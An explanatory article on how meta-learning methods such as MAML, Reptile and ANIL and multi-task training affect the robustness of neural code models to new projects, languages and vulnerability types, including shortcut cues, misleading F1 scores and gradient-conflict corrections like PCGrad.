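# Meta-learning and multi-task training for making neural code models robust across domains

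## Why code models fail on unfamiliar code

A neural code model is a neural network trained on source code to classify, search, summarise or write it. Developers usually train one in two steps. They first pre-train the network on a large general corpus, without targeting a specific task. CodeBERT, an encoder used in many experiments in this field, was pre-trained to fill in hidden tokens and detect substituted ones. Developers then fine-tune the network on a smaller dataset for one task. Users of large language models often skip fine-tuning and describe the task in a prompt.

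Four tasks matter here. Code search ranks code snippets by how well they match a query in ordinary language. Summarisation produces a short description of a function. Generation produces new code or completes a partly written function, and researchers can check the result by running tests. Vulnerability detection determines whether a piece of code, usually one function, contains a security flaw.

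Code models tend to do well on test code from the same sources as their training data and worse on code from elsewhere. A group of code samples with a common origin or kind is usually called a domain, and a difference between the training data and the data a model is used on is called a distribution shift. Meta-learning and multi-task training are two ways to train a model so that its performance drops less when the domain changes.

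### Three kinds of shift

The best-known case is code from a new project. *Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features* (2026) reports an experiment in which a vulnerability detector was trained on FFmpeg, a video library, and then run on QEMU, a machine emulator. Both are written in C. The detector's PR-AUC, which summarises how well it ranks flawed functions above safe ones, fell from about 0.64 on a random split to 0.43–0.44 on the new project.

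How much accuracy a model loses on unfamiliar code depends heavily on which project it learned from and which it is tested on. Li, Chen and Yang (2021), in *Estimating Predictive Uncertainty Under Program Data Distribution Shift*, trained a small network to predict the names of Java methods from their bodies. Its accuracy fell by 4% in relative terms between the Spring framework and the build tool Gradle, but by 58% between Presto and Elasticsearch, two data systems. On later releases of the training projects, up to seven years newer, it fell by less than 3%.

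A new programming language changes the syntax, the library calls and the typical flaws. A vulnerability detector trained on C may have learned to look for a memory copy with no length check, but a typical flaw in PHP is a database query with user input pasted into it. *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection* (2026) attributes cross-language failures to memorised surface cues.

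The third shift is to a new vulnerability type. Researchers usually define types by the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of software flaws. A detector might train on out-of-bounds writes (CWE-787) and then have to detect a use-after-free (CWE-416), where a program keeps using memory it has already released. The project and the language can stay the same, but the detector has to find a different kind of flaw. Even a model that learned no misleading patterns in training may have learned nothing that helps it find the new type.

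*Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) compares some of these shifts side by side. It tests a model on pairs made up of a vulnerable function and its repaired version, and counts a pair as correct only if the model judges both functions correctly. The model was right on 22.5% of pairs with unseen patterns, 19.8% of pairs from later code and 18.9% of pairs from new projects. Guessing at random on each function would get 25%. Unlike in the Java experiment, moving to later code hurt performance nearly as much as moving to new projects.

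The same work offers an explanation for the new-project result. A code model turns each function into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and functions the model treats as similar have embeddings that are close together. Unfamiliar macros and coding conventions placed safe, repaired functions near vulnerable training examples, which caused false alarms. Distance from the training data only partly explains the model's errors, because some vulnerability types remained hard regardless of how close they were to that data.

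### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but doesn't make the label true. For example, if one module contains most of a project's known flaws and its functions all use a variable called `pkt_ctx`, a flaw detector can score well on that project by flagging functions that use that name. This shortcut fails on projects where the name never occurs or occurs in safe code.

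Li, Li and colleagues (2024) argued in *Unveiling Project-Specific Bias in Neural Code Models* that code models do badly on new projects because they rely on names specific to the projects they were trained on. They examined their models with integrated gradients, which divides a model's output among its input tokens. The calculation starts with a blank input, moves in small steps to the real one, and adds up how strongly the output responds to each token along the way. Many of the tokens with the highest totals were variable and function names that the project's programmers had made up, which rarely appear in other codebases.

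The team then built a score, Cond-Idf, to predict which tokens models would rely on. It is high for tokens that occur often with a particular label and rarely elsewhere, such as a name that appears in code labeled "vulnerable" and almost nowhere else. The scores correlated strongly with the tokens the models actually relied on, which suggests that models learn these cues in ordinary training unless something discourages it.

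Li and colleagues' remedy uses latent logical relations among the samples to regularise training, constraining what the model learns so that misleading cues have less influence. On two program-analysis tasks, models trained this way did better on new projects and were more robust to adversarial changes to the code, without losing accuracy on the projects they had trained on.

Later work has confirmed that code models rely heavily on identifier names. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, renamed identifiers without changing what the programs did. They measured code search by mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 when the right snippet always comes first. Fine-tuned CodeBERT's score fell from 93 to 73 when placeholders such as `var0` replaced the names, and to 37 when the names came from an unrelated program. The unrelated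 names also shifted code summaries towards the other program's purpose. Larger prompted models, including GPT-4o-mini, also lost accuracy.

Using names is not always a shortcut, though, because a good name gives accurate information about the code, and a code search engine should use it. Models also don't always depend on names. In a control experiment by Shen and colleagues, the model had to infer a variable's type when nearby code already determined the answer, and renaming the variable changed accuracy by only −3.2 to +2.2 percentage points, with no consistent direction.

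Deleting project-specific names should help a detector on a new project if those names are the main obstacle. It helped slightly in the FFmpeg-to-QEMU experiment, where *Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features* reports PR-AUC gains of 0.010 to 0.028. Oddly, the version that used only code metrics (numerical measurements of the code) gained the most, which makes it harder to credit the whole improvement to removing misleading names.

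Other shortcuts are not specific to one project. In *Mitigating fix reversal*, Bian, Li and colleagues (2026) studied PrimeVul, a widely used dataset of real vulnerabilities and their fixes. Only 0.27% of its shortest training functions are vulnerable, compared with 9.38% of the longest. Ranking functions by length alone detects vulnerabilities about as well as fine-tuned CodeBERT does. To test whether detectors use length, the team padded vulnerable functions with wordless comments, which don't change what the code does. The predicted probability of a vulnerability went up.

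Repairs usually add code, and in 81% of the training pairs the fixed function is longer than the vulnerable one. Where a fix lengthened the function by more than 15%, CodeBERT gave the vulnerable version the higher score in only 25.8% of pairs, far worse than guessing. Training on more projects may weaken the influence of a misleading variable name, but there is no obvious reason it would remove a cue like length, which works in nearly all of them.

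### How researchers measure robustness

The basic tool is an out-of-distribution (OOD) test, which evaluates a model on domains that researchers kept out of training. A random split doesn't keep domains separate, since functions from one project end up in both the training and test sets. In *Software Vulnerability Detection Using a Lightweight Graph Neural Network* (2026), researchers instead held out every function from 95 randomly chosen projects in the DiverseVul dataset. They used 90% of the remaining data for training and 10% for validation. The same method works for holding out languages or CWE types.

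Such tests often reveal a sizeable gap. In *Evaluating the Out-of-Domain Generalization in Source Code Vulnerability Detection*, Ho Le Viet, Nguyen Kim and Ta Quang (2026) sorted test data from several standard collections by its distance from the training data. Accuracy and F1 fell by 10–25%, with the largest drops on the most distant data.

Holding a project out of fine-tuning does not guarantee that the model has never seen it, because the pre-training corpus may contain it. *Unmasking the Genuine Type Inference Capabilities of LLMs for Java Code Snippets* (2025) reports that the training set of StarCoder2, an open code model, contained a benchmark that had been public on GitHub since 2017. On a new, unreleased benchmark, the precision of the models tested dropped by up to 59%, although some of that drop could reflect harder questions rather than the absence of leaked data.

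In a zero-shot test, the model is given no labelled examples from the new domain, while in a few-shot test it is given a handful, such as ten labelled functions from the new project, which must then stay out of the test set. Zero-shot scores measure how well the model's existing training carries over, while few-shot scores also depend on how well the model adapts and which examples it was given. Comparing a few-shot method with a zero-shot baseline therefore does not separate the effect of the training method from that of the extra examples. A fairer baseline is an ordinary model fine-tuned on the same examples.

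"Few-shot" has a slightly different meaning for prompted models, where the examples go into the prompt and the weights don't change. Shen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo, now an old model, whether descriptions matched code snippets. Two examples raised its accuracy from 69% to 78% on ordinary code, but only from 56% to 57% on code with misleading names, so they did almost nothing to stop the model from relying on names.

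### F1 and its traps

Accuracy is a poor measure when flaws are rare. If one function in 100 is vulnerable, a program that declares everything safe is 99% accurate and finds nothing, as *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026) points out. Most papers report F1 instead. It combines precision, the share of alarms that are right, with recall, the share of flaws that the detector finds:

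F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low if either is low. But a detector that calls every sample vulnerable still gets an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of vulnerable samples in the test set, because its recall is 1 and its precision is p. On a balanced set, this baseline is 66.7%. *AEGIS* (2026) calculates it for a PrimeVul test set with 435 vulnerable and 435 repaired functions, where such a detector has a false-alarm rate of 100%.

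A fine-tuned model can score about the same as one that flags every function as vulnerable. In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to separate vulnerable functions from unrelated safe ones, and it reached an F1 of 83.65%. They then kept the vulnerable functions and replaced the safe ones with repaired versions of the vulnerable code. F1 was still 72.69%, but the model flagged 94% of the repaired functions as vulnerable. The published rates imply that about 57% of this test set was vulnerable, so flagging everything would have scored about 72.8%.

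Newer and larger models fail too. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8, on six sets of function pairs, each pair containing a vulnerable function and its repaired version. Across the 42 combinations of model and set, F1 had a rank correlation of +0.86 with how often a model flagged both functions as vulnerable, but only +0.16 with how often it judged the pair correctly. On the largest set, GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 of the seven models (0.672), but it flagged both functions in 82% of pairs and judged only 11% of pairs correctly.

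A balanced test set also overstates how well a detector will work where flaws are scarce. A detector with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate has 89% precision and an F1 of 84% on a balanced set. If the same detector scans 10,000 functions, of which 100 (1%) are vulnerable, it finds 80 of them and raises 990 false alarms on the other 9,900. Its precision drops to 80 out of 1,070, about 7.5%, and its F1 to about 14%.

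*From Lab to Reality* (2025) tested trained detectors on recent Linux vulnerabilities and found F1 scores between 3.47% and 8.65%. Some detectors had recall near 100% but precision of about 2%, so roughly 49 of every 50 alarms were false.

A model's F1 can fall on a new domain because a smaller share of the samples there are vulnerable, even if the model is no worse at detecting flaws. PR-AUC has the same weakness, since a random ranking scores roughly the share of vulnerable samples, and this may explain some of the drop between FFmpeg and QEMU. To support a claim of robustness convincingly, a study should report the share of vulnerable samples and the false-alarm rate, and preferably test the model on vulnerable functions paired with their repaired versions. Even then, label errors in the datasets make the result less certain.

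Meta-learning aims to produce a model that can adapt to a new domain from a handful of labelled examples. Its best-known form, MAML, searches for starting weights that adapt well after a few training steps. Multi-task training minimises a weighted sum of the losses on several tasks. This is meant to produce a model that works in a new domain without adaptation, because a cue that helps on only one task does little to reduce the total loss.

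## How meta-learning prepares a model to adapt

Each training example in meta-learning is a small learning problem, rather than a single labelled function as in ordinary training. It contains a handful of labelled functions to learn from and others to check the result.

*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced MAML, which works with any network trained by gradient descent and adds no new parts to it.

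### MAML step by step

Suppose a team wants a vulnerability detector that can adapt to a new project from ten labelled functions, and has training data from 200 projects. MAML repeats four steps:

1. Sample a few tasks, here a few of the 200 projects. From each project, draw a support set of ten labelled functions and a separate query set.
2. For each project, copy the current starting weights and take one or a few gradient steps on the support set.
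3. Measure the loss of each adapted copy on its project's query set.
4. Adjust the starting weights to lower the sum of the query losses, then throw the adapted copies away.

Call the starting weights θ, and write L(θ; S) for the loss on a support set S and L(θ; Q) for the loss on a query set Q. With a single gradient step, the inner update for task i is

θᵢ′ = θ − α ∇L(θ; Sᵢ)

and the outer update is

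θ ← θ − β ∇ Σᵢ L(θᵢ′; Qᵢ)

where α and β are step sizes. The loss in the outer update is measured at the adapted weights θᵢ′, but the gradient is taken with respect to the starting weights θ. By the chain rule, the query gradient at θᵢ′ has to be multiplied by (I − αH), where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the support loss. This factor captures how a small change in the starting weights would have changed the adapted ones.

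After training, the team runs only the inner update. It fine-tunes θ on ten labelled functions from the new project and uses the resulting model.

### First-order MAML and Reptile

Second derivatives take a lot of computation, so many implementations leave them out. First-order MAML drops the factor (I − αH) and applies the query gradient directly to the starting weights. Finn and colleagues compared the two versions on miniImageNet, an image benchmark where the model must distinguish five classes it has never seen. With five examples per class, full MAML reached 63.11% accuracy, and the first-order version reached 63.15% with about 33% faster computation.

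Reptile, which Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, proposed, is simpler still. It samples a task, trains on it for k steps to reach some weights φ, and moves the starting weights part of the way there:

θ ← θ + ε(φ − θ)

Reptile needs no query set. With one gradient step per task (k = 1), it is the same as joint training, which minimises the average loss over all tasks without an adaptation step. With more steps the two differ, because the later gradients are computed from weights that have already moved towards the task. *Task Vector Descent* interprets Reptile as approximately minimising the sum of the losses along the whole adaptation path, whereas first-order MAML uses only the loss at the end of that path.

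 As *Task Vector Descent* (2026) also notes, the updates of both methods contain a term that pushes gradients from the same task into agreement.

### Agreement between support and query gradients

That term is easiest to see in MAML with one inner step. If α is small, a first-order expansion of the query loss after adaptation gives

L(θ − α∇L(θ; S); Q) ≈ L(θ; Q) − α ∇L(θ; S) · ∇L(θ; Q)

The first term on the right is the loss that joint training minimises. The second subtracts the dot product of the support and query gradients, which is positive when a step that lowers the support loss also lowers the query loss. MAML therefore favours weights from which learning on a few functions in a project helps with others in that project.

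Nichol and colleagues derived the same term for MAML, first-order MAML and Reptile. Over k gradient computations, its weight relative to the joint-training term is 2(k − 1)α in MAML, (k − 1)α in first-order MAML and (k − 1)α/2 in Reptile. The approximation holds only while αk is small.

This term encourages agreement only between batches from the same task, so it does not discourage project-specific shortcuts. For example, a variable name that predicts flaws in only one project helps on both that project's support set and its query set. At best, MAML makes it easy for the model to drop one project's cues and learn another's, but the model needs labels from the new project to do so.

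### A worked example with two tasks

A model with a single weight θ illustrates MAML's trade-off. The loss on each task is ½a(θ − c)², where c is the best weight for the task and the curvature a determines how steeply the loss rises away from c. Task A has a = 1 and c = 0, and Task B has a = 3 and c = 4. The step size is 0.3.

Joint training minimises the sum of the two losses, so its solution is the average of the two values of c, weighted by curvature: (1 × 0 + 3 × 4) / 4 = 3.

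MAML minimises the sum of the task losses after one gradient step. A step multiplies the distance to c by 1 − 0.3a, which is 0.7 for task A and 0.1 for task B. One step nearly solves task B from any starting point but makes little progress on task A, so the best starting point is close to A's solution. The weights in the average become a(1 − 0.3a)², or 0.49 for A and 0.03 for B, and MAML's solution is 0.12 / 0.52 ≈ 0.23.

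The same arithmetic gives the starting points for first-order MAML and for Reptile with two steps per task:

| Method | Starting θ | Summed loss before adaptation | Summed loss after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 3.00 | 6.0 | 2.22 |
| Reptile (two steps) | 2.64 | 6.3 | 1.74 |
| First-order MAML | 1.20 | 12.5 | 0.47 |
| MAML | 0.23 | 21.3 | 0.23 |

MAML's loss is about a tenth of joint training's after adaptation, but more than three times as high before it. MAML is designed to make a model robust once it has adapted to a few labelled examples from a new domain. A team that runs a MAML-trained detector on a new project without labelling any examples from it can't count on that robustness, and might have done better with joint training.

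If the two curvatures were equal, one step would shrink both distances by the same factor. Joint training and MAML would then both choose θ = 2, and MAML would have no advantage even though the tasks have different solutions.

*Online Meta-Learning* (2019) uses a similar quadratic example to show how MAML and joint training differ. In *Modeling and Optimization Trade-off in Meta-learning*, Gao and Sener (2020) derived the general solution for linear regression. They proved that, with enough data and a suitable step size, MAML's solution after adaptation performs at least as well as joint training's solution before adaptation. But with few tasks and few samples per task, joint training often performed better in their simulations even after adaptation, because MAML's solution is harder to estimate.

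Neural networks can show the same pattern. In an experiment by Nichol and colleagues, each task was to fit a sine wave with a random height and phase. The waves average to zero, so a jointly trained network can do no better than output zero everywhere. Networks trained with MAML or Reptile also output roughly zero at first, but they fit a new wave closely after 32 gradient steps on ten points.

Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The Curse of Low Task Diversity*, measured the effect on miniImageNet. A MAML-trained network scored 20.0% before adaptation, which is chance for five classes, and 62.4% after five gradient steps. The starting score is low because the numbering of the classes changes from task to task, so no model can predict it. In vulnerability detection, the label "vulnerable" means the same thing in every project, so an unadapted detector could well beat chance, although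 MAML doesn't train for performance before adaptation.

### Distances and generated weights

Prototypical networks, the best-known distance-based method, adapt without any gradient steps. The network turns each support example into an embedding and averages the embeddings of each class to get a prototype. A flaw detector would have one prototype for vulnerable code and one for safe code. A new function gets the label of the nearer prototype. Training uses support and query sets, as in MAML, and adjusts the network so that the embeddings of query examples fall near the right prototype.

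Adapting this way takes little compute, but it works best when each class forms a single cluster. Vulnerable code may not form one, since a buffer overflow and a database injection have little in common. A repaired function can also be very close to its vulnerable original.

Proto-MAML combines the two approaches. Choosing the nearest prototype by squared distance is equivalent to using a linear output layer in which a class with prototype p has weights 2p and bias −‖p‖². Proto-MAML initializes the output layer with these values and then takes MAML's gradient steps. Adaptation therefore starts with a classifier built from the new task's examples.

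In a third family, one network generates the weights of another. Pian, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *MetaTPTrans*, applied this to code in several programming languages. Their generator turns the name of a language into a vector P and computes each generated weight matrix as

W = M′ diag(P) M

where diag(P) is a matrix with P on its diagonal. All languages share M and M′, so only P differs between them, and the factorised form needs far less memory than generating every entry of W separately.

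Although its designers call it meta-learning, this method has no support set and doesn't learn from examples of a new task. It requires the language to be known, and a language missing from training has no trained vector. The method therefore helps one model serve several known languages rather than adapt to an unknown one.

### What counts as a task in code

In image benchmarks, researchers create tasks by drawing a few classes at random. Code data can be divided in several natural ways, and the choice determines what kind of shift the model is trained to handle.

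Dividing by project gives many tasks, but most are tiny. Arakelyan, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Distributional Shifts in Large Language Models for Code Analysis*, grouped JavaScript functions by organisation, repository and folder. For MAML they kept only groups with at least 96 functions, so that each could be split into one set for adapting the model and another for evaluating it. Only 195 of 9,737 organisations, 147 of 15,858 repositories and 100 of 25,268 folders were large enough. They acknowledge that this kind of filter skews the data towards larger projects. A model trained on the remaining groups gets no training on small projects, which are the most likely to be short of labels.

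Dividing the data into tasks by programming language gives plenty of data per task but only a handful of tasks. Dividing by CWE type matches the goal of recognising new kinds of flaw. For example, one task could be to separate use-after-free bugs from safe code. However, rare types are hard to use because they have too few examples to fill both a support set and a query set.

The easiest way to create tasks is to split the data into random batches. If the batches come from one pooled dataset, they all have the same underlying distribution and differ only by chance. In the two-task example, both tasks would have the same a and c. Joint training already finds the best weights for that case, and one more gradient step can't improve on them. MAML may still have a mild regularising effect, since it favours weights where a gradient step on one batch also helps on another, but it doesn't train the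 model to adapt to a new distribution.

The code search method CDCS, from *Cross-Domain Deep Code Search with Few-Shot Meta Learning* (Chai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), comes close to this. Its algorithm divides each source language's data into batches, pools them and draws tasks from the pool at random. With Java and Python as the source languages, the pool contains many batches but only about two kinds of task.

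Even well-separated tasks may not force a model to adapt. If one set of weights fits every training project, the gradients on the support sets are close to zero, and the model can do well on the query sets without using the support sets. Image benchmarks prevent this by shuffling the class numbers between tasks, but vulnerability detection has no such safeguard because the labels mean the same thing in every project.

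The size of the support set matters too. In *Understanding Transfer Learning and Gradient-Based Meta-Learning Techniques*, Huisman, Plaat and van Rijn (2023) trained MAML with different numbers of examples per class, then tested it on image tasks with one example per class. The model performed worse as the number of examples per class in training increased. A team that expects to label ten functions per project should probably train on support sets of ten.

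### Does MAML learn to adapt?

MAML could work in two ways. The starting weights might be unusually easy to change, so that a few gradient steps reshape the whole network for the new task. Or the weights might already compute features that suit most tasks, so that only the output layer has to change.

*Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (Raghu et al., 2019) found strong evidence for reusable features. The researchers trained a network with MAML as usual, then froze every layer except the output layer during adaptation. On miniImageNet, accuracy fell only from 46.9% to 46.3% with one example per class, and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five. Even without freezing, these layers barely changed during adaptation. Their representations before and after had a similarity above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with below 0.5 for the output layer.

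The team then built ANIL ("almost no inner loop"), which adapts only the output layer in both training and testing. It roughly matched MAML on miniImageNet and beat it on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters. Accuracy stayed comparable when they discarded the output layer after training and classified by similarity to the support examples, much as a prototypical network does.

*MAML and ANIL Provably Learn Representations* (2022) proves that, in a simplified model where all tasks share one underlying representation, MAML and ANIL both recover it if the tasks are diverse enough. The proof for MAML also requires a starting point closer to the solution. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise concludes that MAML mainly learns good features.

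Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2020) replied in *BOIL* that reusing features works only when new tasks resemble the old ones. Their method, the reverse of ANIL, freezes the output layer and adapts everything below it. With five examples per class, it scored 66.5% on miniImageNet, against 61.8% for MAML. The gap was wider across domains. When trained on cars and tested on birds, BOIL scored 45.9% and MAML 32.2%. The team says the settings suited BOIL better, but reports that BOIL still led when each method used its own best settings.

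Raghu and colleagues described what MAML does on familiar kinds of task, and Oh and colleagues showed that a different way of adapting can do better on unfamiliar ones. These findings are compatible, but the second matters more for robustness because a new project or language may need features that the old ones did not.

Another objection is that ordinary training may produce equally good features. Huisman and colleagues compared MAML and Reptile with a network trained on all the classes together, whose output layer they then refitted for each new task. The ordinary network's features separated unseen classes better in every setting they tried. They argue that these features help the network when the test data differs from the training data, while MAML and Reptile specialise in learning quickly on tasks like those they trained on. This seems to conflict with *Meta-Learning and Universality*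 (2017), which found that MAML handled tasks outside its training distribution well. However, that paper compared MAML with recurrent meta-learners, which learn their own update rule, rather than with an ordinary pre-trained network.

The differences were smaller in two other comparisons. In 2022 experiments by Miranda and colleagues, a MAML-trained network reached 59.7% accuracy on miniImageNet and an ordinarily trained one reached 60.1% when only their output layers were refitted. The team used the same architecture and optimiser for both networks and trained both to convergence, which they suspect was not done in earlier comparisons.

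Miranda, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Pre-Training Truly Better than Meta-Learning?*, extended the comparison to 21 benchmarks. On average, pre-training performed better on benchmarks with similar tasks, and MAML performed better on those with diverse tasks. Both average differences were below 0.2 standard deviations, which statisticians usually consider small. With GPT-2, a language model, the two methods did not differ significantly.

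Nearly all of this evidence comes from small image networks trained from scratch. A code model such as CodeBERT already has general features from pre-training before MAML begins. If MAML mostly provides features, it has less to add to such a model, and the GPT-2 result also suggests this. A MAML-trained model should therefore be compared with an ordinary model trained on the same source projects and the same ten target functions.

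### Costs in computation and labels

With k inner steps, MAML computes k + 1 gradients per task for each update of the starting weights, while joint training computes one. Full MAML also has to differentiate back through all k steps. Nichol and colleagues point out that this makes it poorly suited to adaptation over many steps. ANIL avoids much of this work, and Raghu and colleagues found that its training iterations were 1.7 times as fast as MAML's and its inference 4.1 times as fast.

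MAML also tends to need more data. In the theoretical bounds that Gao and Sener cite, the number of samples needed to optimise to a given accuracy ε grows as 1/ε⁴ for joint training and 1/ε⁶ for MAML. Halving ε therefore takes 16 times as many samples for joint training and 64 times as many for MAML. In their tests on eight simulated robot problems, with equal amounts of training experience, joint training matched or beat MAML on five. MAML did better on two others, but only with larger samples, and the lead switched between the two methods on the last.

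Labels for code search and summarisation are easy to get because programmers' own comments can serve as descriptions of the code. Vulnerability labels usually require an expert or a record of past fixes, and MAML requires them for many training projects and then for the new one.

The second requirement takes more work than just labelling ten functions. If 1% of a project's functions are vulnerable, a reviewer who picks functions at random has to read about 500 to find five vulnerable ones. Known past flaws would shorten the search, but a new project may not have any on record. Skipping the labels is not a good alternative. In Arakelyan and colleagues' experiments on code summarisation and generation, every training method they tried, including MAML, did worse without adaptation than models adapted on a few examples.

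## How multi-task training builds a shared model

Multi-task training needs no support set. It minimises a weighted sum of the task losses:

L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ Lᵢ(θ)

Here Lᵢ is the average loss on task i and wᵢ is the weight the developers give it. The tasks share most of the parameters in θ, but each task often has its own small output layer, called a head. With equal wᵢ and no separate heads, this is the joint training compared with MAML above.

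### One training step

Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Many Skills*, trained code models on four tasks together: code search, vulnerability detection, finding duplicate code and predicting which tests fail erratically. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw an equally large batch from each task and merge the four batches.
2. Run the merged batch through the shared encoder.
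3. Send each task's samples to that task's head and compute four losses.
4. Weight and add the losses, then backpropagate the sum.

Each head receives gradients only from its own loss, while the shared weights receive gradients from all four losses. In the versions that use less computation, the pre-trained encoder stays frozen, and the shared weights are in small modules inserted into it. The clearest benefit was a reduction in computation of up to 85%, with accuracy close to that of separately trained models.

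Tasks can help each other only if their losses train the same weights. *Multi-task LLMs for Bug Classification* (Rozanov, 2026) adds a head that marks buggy lines to a language model that can still predict the next token. The original weights stay frozen and only the bug-finding loss trains the new parts, so neither task improves the other. The best version ranked a buggy line first in 16.3% of test files from Defects4J, a set of Java bugs. An ordinarily fine-tuned model scored 21.7% on its training data and 0% on the test data. That model was larger and had to generate its answers as text, so the comparison is weak evidence about multi-task training.

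### Many domains or many objectives

Papers use "multi-task" for two designs. In one, a model is trained on a single objective across many domains, such as detecting flaws in seven programming languages. In the other, a model is trained on many objectives over the same code, such as detecting a flaw, locating the faulty line and explaining the problem.

Training on many domains provides more data, which matters most for languages with few labelled flaws. It should also favour features that work across domains, since a variable name that predicts flaws in only one of 200 projects improves only one of the 200 losses.

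Joint training penalises a project-specific cue, such as a name, only when it causes errors in another training project, for example because the same name appears there in safe code. If the name never occurs in the other 199 projects, relying on it doesn't increase the loss there, and the gradient still favours learning it, only more slowly. A large network has room for hundreds of such cues.

Adding objectives is meant to help the model learn the real cause of the label. Function length, for example, can help predict whether a function is vulnerable, but not which line is at fault. To locate the line, the shared weights have to represent something about the code itself. Ideally, the detection head will then use that information too, but it can keep relying on length while the location head uses better features.

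Extra objectives also add no new code to the training data, so a model trained to detect, locate and explain flaws in one project still learns only from that project's code. It will do better on other projects only if it learns to recognise the cause of a flaw and that cause looks similar in their code.

### Instruction tuning combines the two

In instruction tuning, developers write the task into the prompt and train the model to produce the answer as text. All tasks then share the same next-token loss and output layer, so examples from different domains and with different objectives can go into one dataset. For example, in *Parameter-Efficient Multi-Task Fine-Tuning in Code-Related Tasks*, Haque, Afrin and Mastropaolo (2026) trained models to generate and summarise Java and Python code and to translate between Java and C#.

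Yang, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Security Vulnerability Detection with Multitask Self-Instructed Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, turned each vulnerable function into a dialogue between a student and a teacher. The student asks whether the code is vulnerable, then what the flaw is and which lines need repair. The safe examples are repaired functions, and their dialogues end after the teacher answers that there is no vulnerability, so the model trains on explaining flaws and locating the lines to repair only with vulnerable code.

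Answers of different lengths can distort the weighting of tasks. Suppose a verdict takes one token and an explanation takes 49. If the loss is an average over all 50 tokens, the verdict gets 2% of the weight. Yang and colleagues avoid this with a formula from MFTCoder, a framework for multi-task fine-tuning. The formula averages the loss over the tokens within each task and then across tasks, so the verdict and the explanation get 50% each.

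### When tasks conflict

Training on one task can make a model worse at another, which researchers call negative transfer. One possible cause is that the tasks pull the shared weights in different directions.

Suppose a model has two shared weights, and its loss gradient is g₁ = (4, 1) on C code and g₂ = (−1, 1) on PHP code. The dot product of these gradients is −3, and their cosine is −3/√34 ≈ −0.51. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) calls two gradients conflicting when their cosine is negative.

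An ordinary step moves the weights against the sum of the gradients, (3, 2). For a small step size η, each loss falls by η times the dot product of its own gradient with (3, 2). The C loss falls by 14η and the PHP loss rises by η, so the total loss, which training minimizes, still falls by 13η.

Yu and colleagues' method, PCGrad, removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

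g₁′ = (4, 1) + (3/2)(−1, 1) = (2.5, 2.5)

g₂′ = (−1, 1) + (3/17)(4, 1) ≈ (−0.29, 1.18)

The corrected gradients add up to about (2.21, 3.68). A step in this direction lowers the C loss by 12.5η and the PHP loss by about 1.5η. PCGrad leaves gradients unchanged when they don't conflict.

*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma et al., 2022) proves that PCGrad amounts to changing the loss weights at every step. Here PCGrad multiplies the C gradient by 1.18 and the PHP gradient by 2.5, which gives the same (2.21, 3.68). Fixed weights could also have prevented the damage at this point, because weighting PHP anywhere between 1.5 and about 5.7 times as heavily as C lowers both losses. PCGrad may have an advantage because it recalculates the weights as the gradients change.

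Yu and colleagues acknowledge that conflict between gradients is harmless on its own. They expect it to hurt training when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss curves sharply. A step then improves the dominant task less than its gradient predicts and harms the other task more. Their proof that a PCGrad step reaches a lower total loss than an ordinary step assumes all of these conditions and a large enough step. For the proof to apply to the C and PHP gradients above, their cosine would have to be −0.61 or lower.

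### Do corrections beat a plain sum?

Yu and colleagues reported large gains from PCGrad, including an improvement of more than 30 percentage points on simulated robot tasks. Kurin and colleagues then compared PCGrad and several similar methods with a plain, equally weighted sum of the task losses, which they call unitary scalarisation. They used three image datasets and a robot benchmark, and trained the plain sum with the usual protections against overfitting and instability. None of the other methods consistently beat it.

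The corrections also slow training, because most of them need a separate gradient for each task. On an image dataset with 40 tasks, PCGrad took about 35 times as long per epoch as the plain sum. On 50 robot tasks, the plain sum took about 15 hours and PCGrad took more than a week. Kurin and colleagues suggest that the corrections work partly by reducing overfitting, which other techniques do with less computation.

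Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tuned the weights of the sum as well. They trained models to translate English into two languages and varied each language's share of the training data, which traced out a Pareto front, the set of results where neither language can improve without the other getting worse. On large datasets, PCGrad and competing methods only reached points on the same front. When one language was Romanian, which had about 1/67 as much data as French, a fixed mix of roughly 30% to 70% gave better test results on both languages than any correction did.

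A new multi-task method can easily appear to beat a baseline just because its learning rate was tuned slightly more carefully. In Xin and colleagues' experiments, the choice of which three learning rates to try caused six to seven times as much variation as the random seed.

Later work suggests why the corrections may achieve less than intended. *Recon* (2023) found that they only slightly reduced how often gradients conflicted, and sometimes increased it. *Delve into the Applicability of Advanced Optimizers for Multi-Task Learning* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) points to momentum as a reason. Optimisers such as Adam typically base about 90% of each update's direction on past gradients, so the update can conflict with a task even after PCGrad has corrected the current gradient. In a test on street scenes, switching momentum off improved the average scores of four correction methods with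 Adam, but made all four much worse with Muon, a newer optimiser.

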